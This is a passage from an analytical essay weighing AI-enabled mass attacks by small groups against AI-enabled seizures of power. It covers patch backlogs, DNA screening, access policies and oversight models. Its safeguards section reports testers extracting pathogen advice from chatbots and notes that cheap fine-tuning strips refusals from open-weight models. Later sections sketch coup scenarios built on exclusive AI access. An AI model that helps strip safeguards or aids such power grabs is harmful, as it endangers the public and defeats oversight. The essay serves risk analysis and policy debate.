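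The open-weight lag only roughly approximates the second term in the formula. Some attackers get a capable model sooner, like the hacktivist who used stolen access to Claude. Others will take longer, because a group that has downloaded a model still has to learn to use it and may lack everything else an attack requires. The calculation also assumes that a defence arrives all at once, but most defences protect some people long before they protect everyone.

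### Whether defence keeps pace

Better defences lower the success rate of attacks, and defences that limit the damage afterwards, such as vaccines, lower their severity. People have mostly allowed new technologies and dealt with problems as they appeared. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks this approach has worked for thousands of innovations and will keep working in the short term. He doubts it will work for AI far more capable than humans, which might create new dangers faster than institutions can adapt. He also points out that there may be no defence as simple as the attack.

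Attackers and defenders may both get better tools at once. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In a simple model of software, rising investment can favour one side at first and then the other.

Imagine a program with 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender use equally good AI, and each finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The attacker can use the flaws that he finds and the defender has not fixed. If the defender fixes a share f of what it finds, the expected number is

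usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − f × p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes everything it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes 12 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

In the middle column, better AI helps the attacker at first, because both sides find more flaws but rarely the same ones. It later helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all of them. In the last column, better AI helps the attacker throughout, because the defender finds flaws but doesn't repair them. Even in the best case, one flaw remains, which may be enough for an attack to succeed.

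The 12 per cent is roughly the share patched so far of the flaws that Claude models found in open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 of these flaws to the programs' maintainers and knew of 629 that had been patched. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the figures for 22 May as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Since then, the patched share has doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

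The backlog may be less alarming than it looks, because many of the reports are recent. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. But outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the sample of findings they reviewed, and Anthropic has a list of nearly 38,000 candidate flaws. It says human review limits how quickly it can process them.

Anthropic's partners have met the same obstacle. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and that checking and patching them then became the slow part. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writes that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, that something about the data looks "fishy", and that Anthropic is asking people to trust it without releasing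 the details. The dashboard addresses only some of his concerns, because it leaves out most details until the period for private disclosure ends.

A patch can also help attackers, because anyone who studies it can find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could turn published patches into working attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. The model succeeded with eight of 18 Firefox patches and produced eight full attacks from 21 Windows patches. The slowest Windows attack took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Many organisations take far longer to update, because they have to test a patch and shut systems down to install it.

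In late October, less than five months later, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had done something similar for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, before users could get the update. Digital Today, citing a Google report, says real attackers used one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another less than ten hours after.

The slow part of defending software is writing and installing fixes, and biological defence is slower still. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, whereas somebody has to manufacture every dose of a vaccine, test the vaccine on people and persuade the public to take it. An AI that finds a weakness in a program can often suggest the repair, but nobody can rewrite the human immune system. If a software defence took three months and a vaccine programme took 18, a four-month lag before attackers caught up would be long enough to finish the software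 defence but would leave people exposed for 14 months before the vaccine programme was complete.

Biologists can stop a danger before anyone has built it, an option that software engineers mostly lack. Nielsen gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are reversed copies of natural ones and which immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists who had been working towards them published a warning and gave up the research. This approach works only while the research is hard enough for a small community to control.

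### DNA orders and other choke points

Biological attackers also need physical materials, which gives defenders a chance to intervene. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send as text files. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is before filling, delaying or refusing the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few choke points between biological knowledge and biological capability. Good screening makes an attack less likely to succeed, however much the attacker has learned from AI.

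Many large companies screen voluntarily, but others don't, and a hostile group can buy from a single careless supplier what the rest would refuse to sell. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, has set targets for 2030 (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

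If the second target applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. A buyer who could approach five at random, with no consequences for being refused, would have an 81 per cent chance of finding one that let the order through. If the first refusal led to the buyer's arrest, the chance would be 28 per cent. Most of the benefit in this example comes from reporting suspicious customers, which the targets as stated do not include, although they do include rules to keep a bad actor from working out which suppliers are lax.

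American law on DNA screening has large gaps. In 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the previous administration's screening framework and promised a stronger one. The policy that followed covers only federally funded science, so it is unlikely to apply to a small hostile group. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress must deal with work that isn't federally funded.

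The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to committee. The open letter that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in June asked for mandatory screening of this kind.

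The standard is also changing. From 13 October 2026, suppliers were to start detecting sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. This matters because AI may help people design sequences with no close natural relative. But predicting what a new sequence will do is harder than matching it to a known one. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted 11 days before the deadline that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

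A purely American rule would also not cover foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and it wants screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. It thinks agreement is plausible because screening places little burden on AI developers and neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that many foreign companies might start screening without a treaty if they had to do so to sell to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

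Dangerous material is harder to stop at the border. US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. An unlabelled tube of laboratory-made DNA also looks much like any other.

### Safeguards on hosted models

Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans lower the attempt rate by putting some people off and the success rate by denying help to others.

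Safeguards can fail in ordinary use. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of five AI services in the summer of 2023, in which questions about planning attacks got relevant answers 30 per cent of the time. Those models are long obsolete, so the figure can't be applied to current ones. But newer safeguards can fail too, as testers found in 2026 when they got detailed advice on pathogens from chatbots. Safeguards still seem to prevent some misuse. Anthropic found that its public models could also turn software patches into attacks, but only after it had switched off their safeguards for the test.

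Most of these protections disappear once a model's parameters are public. AISI explains that anyone who has them can often reverse the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, the safeguards on open-weight models provided little protection. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

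Perfect safeguards on every hosted model would therefore delay a determined group only until an open-weight model caught up, which for hacking takes about four to seven months on current figures. In the earlier example, that delay would shorten the exposed period from 18 months to roughly 11 to 14. The delay is worth having, especially if defenders use the time, but Nielsen doubts that it can last, because armies, open-source developers and people who dislike restrictions will want models that answer everything, and the techniques for building a safe model are easy to reuse for an unsafe one.

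### Wars and weak states

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the training people get in war zones mainly affects the success rate of attacks. They judge that this rate is likely to rise in the near term and highly likely to rise as AI advances. They think the attempt rate is unlikely to rise, because training makes people more capable without making them want to attack.

Many conflicts now provide such training. One count found 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. According to the Global Terrorism Index, roughly nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98 per cent of deaths from terrorism occur in countries at war, where attacks are five to six times as deadly as elsewhere. Most of these attacks are part of the local war, so they are poor evidence about plots to kill millions.

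Thomas Hegghammer, a terrorism researcher, found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad later joined a plot in the West. Plots that included one of these veterans were more likely to kill someone. So most veterans are not a danger, but a few make other people's plots more effective.

Terrorist groups also survive longer in weak states, and a government that cannot control its territory may be unable to control its weapons. Kempkey and colleagues quote a US National Academies report which found that nuclear terrorists would need a state's complicity, the failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself. A war that broke up a nuclear-armed country could therefore also make attacks more severe, regardless of what AI could do.

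AI may eventually spread through the same channels. By 2025, some Ukrainian units had software that let a group of drones coordinate a strike after one operator picked the target. Kempkey and colleagues have not seen such AI abilities pass from a war zone to terrorists, but they consider it a realistic possibility that such a transfer would make future attacks more severe. The war in Ukraine also offers some evidence that technology can favour defenders, because cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed attacks by armoured vehicles.

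### Whether the majority uses the same tools

Almost everyone opposes a hostile small group, so its potential victims have far more people, money and computing power than it does. If they use AI to detect plots and repair weaknesses, attacks are less likely to succeed, and if they use it to organise a faster response, those that succeed do less harm.

Defenders have clearly begun using AI to find software flaws. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* reports Epoch AI's view that a recent jump in reported flaws reflects discovery by AI. Thousands of these flaws remain unpatched, which suggests that defenders are better at finding problems than at organising to fix them. A maintainer who receives 50 new reports may have no more time than before, and the companies that depend on the program can each wait for someone else to pay for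 the fixes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a survey of 272 experts. The experts thought that users and the public were most exposed to AI risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. People who bear little of the harm have less reason to prevent it.

The same experts expected practical countermeasures to make AI's harms less severe. But even with those measures, they gave weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This is partly because the survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and a large cyberattack might cause losses on that scale without killing anybody. The weapons and cyberattacks category also includes attacks by states.

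### What can be measured today

Some of these conditions already produce regular figures, while others depend almost entirely on judgement.

| Condition | Terms it mainly moves | What can be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of frontier capability | Attempt rate, success rate | The open-weight lag, well for hacking and general ability |
| Pace of defence | Success rate, severity | Time to patch software; vaccine timelines only roughly |
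| DNA screening | Success rate | Share of suppliers that screen, and how many catch test orders |
| Safeguards on hosted models | Attempt rate, success rate | How often testers get past them, but not how many plotters they deter |
| Wars and weak states | Success rate, sometimes severity | Number of wars and fighters, but hardly the skills they pass on |
| Use of AI by the majority | Success rate, severity | Flaws found and fixed, but not plots prevented |

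Estimates of the exposed period are most reliable for software, because both the lag and the time to patch are on record. Neither is well known for biology, where a successful attack could do far more harm. Researchers could not tell from an open-weight model's score on a biology test when a hostile group could carry out the laboratory work, and the time needed for a vaccine would depend on the pathogen, which nobody has seen yet.

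## How the two dangers compare, and how remedies for one affect the other

Keeping a model's parameters secret and monitoring its users make it harder for a small hostile group to carry out an attack, but also give the companies and governments that do this more control over AI. How much of that control is worth accepting depends partly on how the danger of mass destruction by small groups compares with the danger of one actor seizing power.

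### Five points of comparison

| | Destruction by a hostile group | Domination by one actor |
|---|---|---|
| How many could try | Possibly millions as access spreads, though very few would want to | A small number of heads of state, military officials and AI executives |
| What they still lack | Practical skill, materials, and helpers who won't expose them | AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and a lead that rivals cannot close |
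| Severity | Anything up to the death of a large part of humanity | Possibly few deaths, but the loss of political freedom in one country or, at worst, everywhere |
| Reversibility | Nobody can bring back the dead, but survivors can usually rebuild | Past dictatorships have ended, but AI could block the usual ways out |
| Quality of evidence | Laboratory trials, hacking tests and a few failed biological attacks, none near Bostrom's threshold | A long record of ordinary coups, but no attempt with advanced AI |

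More people could attack than could seize power, but that doesn't show which danger is more likely. In an invented example, a million people could attack, each with a one in 100 million chance of succeeding in a given year, and fifty leaders could seize power, each with a one in 5,000 chance in the same year. Both dangers then have a yearly probability of about 1 per cent.

The number of people involved matters more for prevention. Investigators could in principle watch 50 known people closely, although some of those 50 give the investigators their orders. Only rules that apply to everybody would cover a million unknown people.

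The two dangers also differ in what researchers can measure. *AI-enabled coups* counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so there is little doubt that some people will risk their lives for power. But nobody can yet test the machines that would let one person do without supporters. For hostile groups, researchers can measure how much AI helps a novice, but they can hardly measure how many people want to cause mass death.

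AI may also lower the barriers to a biological attack and to a coup at different speeds. An attack requires both skill and materials, and AI might make one easier to get without the other. Davidson and his co-authors think the abilities a coup needs could all appear at around the same time, once AI can automate AI research. If so, governments would have less warning of a coup than they have had of AI's progress in biology.

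### What 272 experts expected

The 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to comparing the two dangers directly. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which were held between September and November 2025.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

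| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe without new measures (95 per cent interval) | 21% (15.1–27.5) | 18% (12.1–24.8) |
| Chance of catastrophe with practical measures | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who named it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The results for the two risks are almost the same. The small differences in the first three rows mean little because the ratings come from partly different people. Experts rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, which was 84 people for weapons and cyberattacks and 80 for concentration of power. When naming their top concerns, everyone could choose from the full list of 24 risks. The two most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by about 73 people, and concentration of power, chosen by 64.

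Neither category matches the danger it seems to describe. The first includes weapons used by states. The second covers concentrated wealth and unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate it as catastrophic without expecting a coup. On the survey's scale, an "authoritarian takeover" counted only as severe, the second-highest level. It reached the top level only if it became permanent or brought down democracy worldwide.

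The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that those who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but these are for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The survey is therefore better evidence that specialists take both dangers about equally seriously than of how likely either danger is.

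The experts expected practical measures to reduce both risks by a similar amount. But the description of those measures was deliberately brief, so the experts may have had different policies in mind. Nobody asked them whether a measure against one risk would make the other worse.

### A choice between three policies

Any restriction needs somebody to enforce it. A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public can still use it, and a police force that reads everyone's messages to find terrorists can also find the government's critics. Wide access gives a would-be ruler's opponents similar tools, but it gives them to hostile groups too.

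The next table shows invented probabilities of each catastrophe under three policies over a fixed period. Under shared oversight, several independent bodies can use the restricted models and check how the others use them.

| Policy | Catastrophe caused by a group | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access | 4% | 1% |
| Restricted access | 1% | 3% |
| Restricted access under shared oversight | 1.5% | 1.2% |

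Restriction prevents three percentage points of one danger and adds two of the other. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a seizure of power is compared with a group catastrophe. If it is w times as bad, then

expected loss = chance of group catastrophe + w × chance of seizure

In percentage points, this is 4 + w for wide access and 1 + 3w for restricted access. The two are equal when w is 1.5. Restricted access is better below that value and wide access is better above it.

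| How many times as bad a seizure is (w) | Wide access | Restricted access | Shared oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 9 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 24 | 61 | 25.5 |

Shared oversight has the lowest expected loss when w, how bad a seizure is relative to a mass attack, is between about 0.3 and 12.5. Someone unsure whether a seizure is half as bad as a mass attack or ten times as bad could therefore still choose shared oversight. This result depends on the invented figures, which assume that oversight removes most of the extra risk of a seizure and lets through only slightly more attacks.

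Putting a value on w is hard. Saeri and colleagues admit that their scale may treat unequal harms as equal, and give the example that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. If it were equivalent to 100 million, w would be 100 for an attack that killed a million people, which favours wide access, and about 0.08 for one that killed 1.2 billion (Bostrom's threshold), which favours restriction. The probabilities would also change, since an attack that kills a million is presumably much more likely than one that kills a billion.

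People who disagree about access may therefore be picturing different catastrophes. Someone will favour restriction if they picture a worldwide plague and a brief military government, and oppose it if they picture a serious but local attack and a permanent dictatorship.

### Restriction and surveillance

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments have tried to keep from terrorists even while possessing some of them. They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard their models' parameters against theft, and hosted models to have safeguards against misuse. Rival states could support these measures, because neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist obtains a pandemic virus.

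Their strategy also includes a check on domination. If one state sought supremacy through AI, its rivals could threaten to sabotage the project. The threat might restrain a country, but it offers little protection against a leader who uses the technology against his own citizens, because foreign governments may not notice or care.

Bostrom considers a harder case, a weapon like his easy bomb, which almost anyone could make from common materials. Punishment would not deter attackers willing to die. He suggests that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a single attacker could be enough. The remaining option is to stop every attempt.

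He imagines a system called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious activity for officers to review. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output. Every country would have to take part, since a pandemic could start in any that refused. He therefore thinks some dangers would require strong global governance as well as surveillance.

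Bostrom argues against waiting until such a weapon exists to build the system, because building it would take years, while a published discovery might leave only days or even hours to respond. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, though he concedes that this would make oppression more likely.

Bostrom does not claim that these benefits outweigh the costs. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority enforce its views. A world government taken over by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. He argues that a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency could serve in place of an agreed world government. The most thorough protection against small groups could therefore involve the same advantage that makes a single dominant actor dangerous.

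Milder restrictions carry much less political risk. Bostrom also suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. Neither measure would do much to help a president silence opponents. In the example, they would lower the chance of a group catastrophe while leaving the chance of a seizure almost unchanged, so they make sense at nearly any value of w.

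### Defences that do not need a ruler

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technology selectively, prioritising technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help people harm one another. Bostrom proposed a similar principle in 2002. Buterin adds that the defences should be decentralised and democratic, so that people do not need a powerful authority to protect them.

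He proposes this because he takes both dangers seriously. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, he says that one obvious answer to dangerous AI is to give all the power to a single organisation, but he fears this would create a "big brother" that nobody on Earth could escape. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First has supported his idea by setting up a programme for companies working on defensive technology.

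Buterin later went further. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that he wants to make the spread of technology mandatory, because he thinks the advantages of size now outpace the forces that used to limit powerful organisations. He also supports adversarial interoperability, which means building products that work with a dominant company's system without its permission. These measures would make monopolies harder to keep. But a rule that forced developers to share their most capable models would also help hostile groups, unless it exempted dangerous abilities.

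Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend wide access on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments could not limit the spread of AI for long, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. They also argue that attempting to limit it would leave the technology with a few companies, and a failure at any one of them could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, or strengthening society's ability to prevent and absorb harm. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but a filter on the recipient's computer can check the links and the sender's address.

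Better defences, such as good vaccines and secure software, would also strengthen a country's case for wide access. If they halved the chance of a group catastrophe under all three policies, restricted access would be better than wide access only when w was below 0.75, instead of 1.5. Wide access would become better than shared oversight when w rose above 6.25, instead of 12.5.

The outcome then depends on whether such defences are possible. Bostrom points out that favouring defensive technology is not a lasting answer to a weapon that is much easier to build than to stop. Resilience also protects better against hacking than against a new disease, because vaccines take much longer than software patches.

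### Several overseers

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and his co-authors propose different limits for different abilities, to keep dangerous ones away from hostile groups without leaving them to one person.

| What the AI can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Give strategic advice | Usually the public, and otherwise a wide range of people that includes all political parties |
| Find and exploit software flaws | First the people who protect critical systems, then a wider group |
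| Carry out AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors |
| Design weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

These limits follow from how each ability could be misused. A terrorist gains relatively little from good political advice, but a president who was the only one with access to it could outmanoeuvre every opponent. Weapons design is useful to both, so access should be limited to a few people, but never to just one. Even people who use AI to repair software need watching, because they could secretly exploit a flaw instead of reporting it.

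Davidson and his co-authors argue that denying access to everyone works only if nobody can get around the safeguards, since the first person to do so would have sole access to the ability.

They apply the same reasoning to proposals for a single national AI project. Such a project could reduce the pressure to race, spend more on safety and guard its models better against foreign spies. But as with Dr Reeves's project in their scenario, outsiders could not properly audit it and no rival could keep it in check. If a government went ahead anyway, they would want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several companies to sell access to its models.

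Overseers can also fail. After OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Buterin as saying that the structure now looked like "an abject failure". The board was supposed to stop the company from taking dangerous risks, but in his view the structure had given power to five unaccountable people who relied on secret information and would not explain themselves. A board like that is a poor model for shared oversight because its members all belonged to one body and outsiders could not check them.

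*Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* raises a longer-term problem. The people who most want power and fight hardest for it tend to get it, and control of very advanced AI would attract some of the worst of these people. If a democracy controlled such a system, a single failure of that democracy might be enough to give a dictator permanent control.

Even a small chance that shared oversight will fail can change which policy is best. When w is 5, shared oversight has an expected loss of 7.5, compared with 9 for wide access and 16 for plain restriction. If one person secretly controlled all the overseers, the country would in effect have plain restriction. If the chance of that is above about 18 per cent, wide access is the better choice. But when w is 1.5, shared oversight is worth trying however likely it is to fail, because even if it fails, the expected loss is no higher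 than under wide access.

### How one danger can lead to the other

An attack can help someone seize power, a link between the two catastrophes that the example has so far left out. Bostrom expects that if terrorists had destroyed several great cities, many people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. *AI-enabled coups* includes catastrophic misuse of AI among the upheavals that could make coups more likely, and cites research linking such upheavals to coups and to elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their power.

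A ruler might stage an attack rather than wait for a real one. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI secretly launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power. He uses the crisis to claim emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. The public would struggle to expose him if only his officials had AI good enough to trace the attack.

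Governments exploited attacks in this way long before AI. The day after an arsonist set fire to the German parliament in February 1933, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties, and it never restored them. A court convicted one man, Marinus van der Lubbe, of starting the fire. But emergency powers do not always end in dictatorship. France declared a state of emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, held a free presidential election while it was in force, and lifted it after almost two years. Hitler had wanted to destroy German democracy since before the fire. In France, courts and voters could still restrain the government.

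Suppose a group catastrophe has a one in four chance of leading to a seizure of power. If we ignore the small overlap between the two dangers, this adds one percentage point to the chance of a seizure under wide access and much less under the other policies, because attacks are most likely under wide access.

| Policy | Group catastrophe | Seizure, if the dangers are separate | Seizure, if attacks can lead to it |
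|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Restricted access | 1% | 3% | 3.25% |
| Shared oversight | 1.5% | 1.2% | about 1.6% |

Restriction is now better than wide access until w reaches 2.4, up from 1.5. Shared oversight is better than wide access at every value of w because it makes both catastrophes less likely. Even someone who cares only about preventing dictatorship therefore has a reason to stop mass attacks. Attacks far too small to count as catastrophes might also give a ruler his excuse, and they would be more common.

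An attempt to seize power could also help hostile groups. A coup that only partly succeeded could split the army and leave weapons or powerful models unguarded, much as civil wars have left arms for militants to collect. Someone preparing to seize power might also develop hacking tools or weapons in secret, with fewer people checking that nobody steals them. This has not yet happened with advanced AI, so how often it would happen is a guess.

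Making emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them would weaken the link between attacks and seizures of power. A would-be ruler would then gain less from a crisis, and the rule wouldn't give terrorists any new ability. France had such a rule, but its parliament renewed the powers six times, then wrote some of them into permanent law before the rest expired. Frightened legislators may be a weak check in the months after an attack, when a ruler has the best chance of exploiting the crisis.
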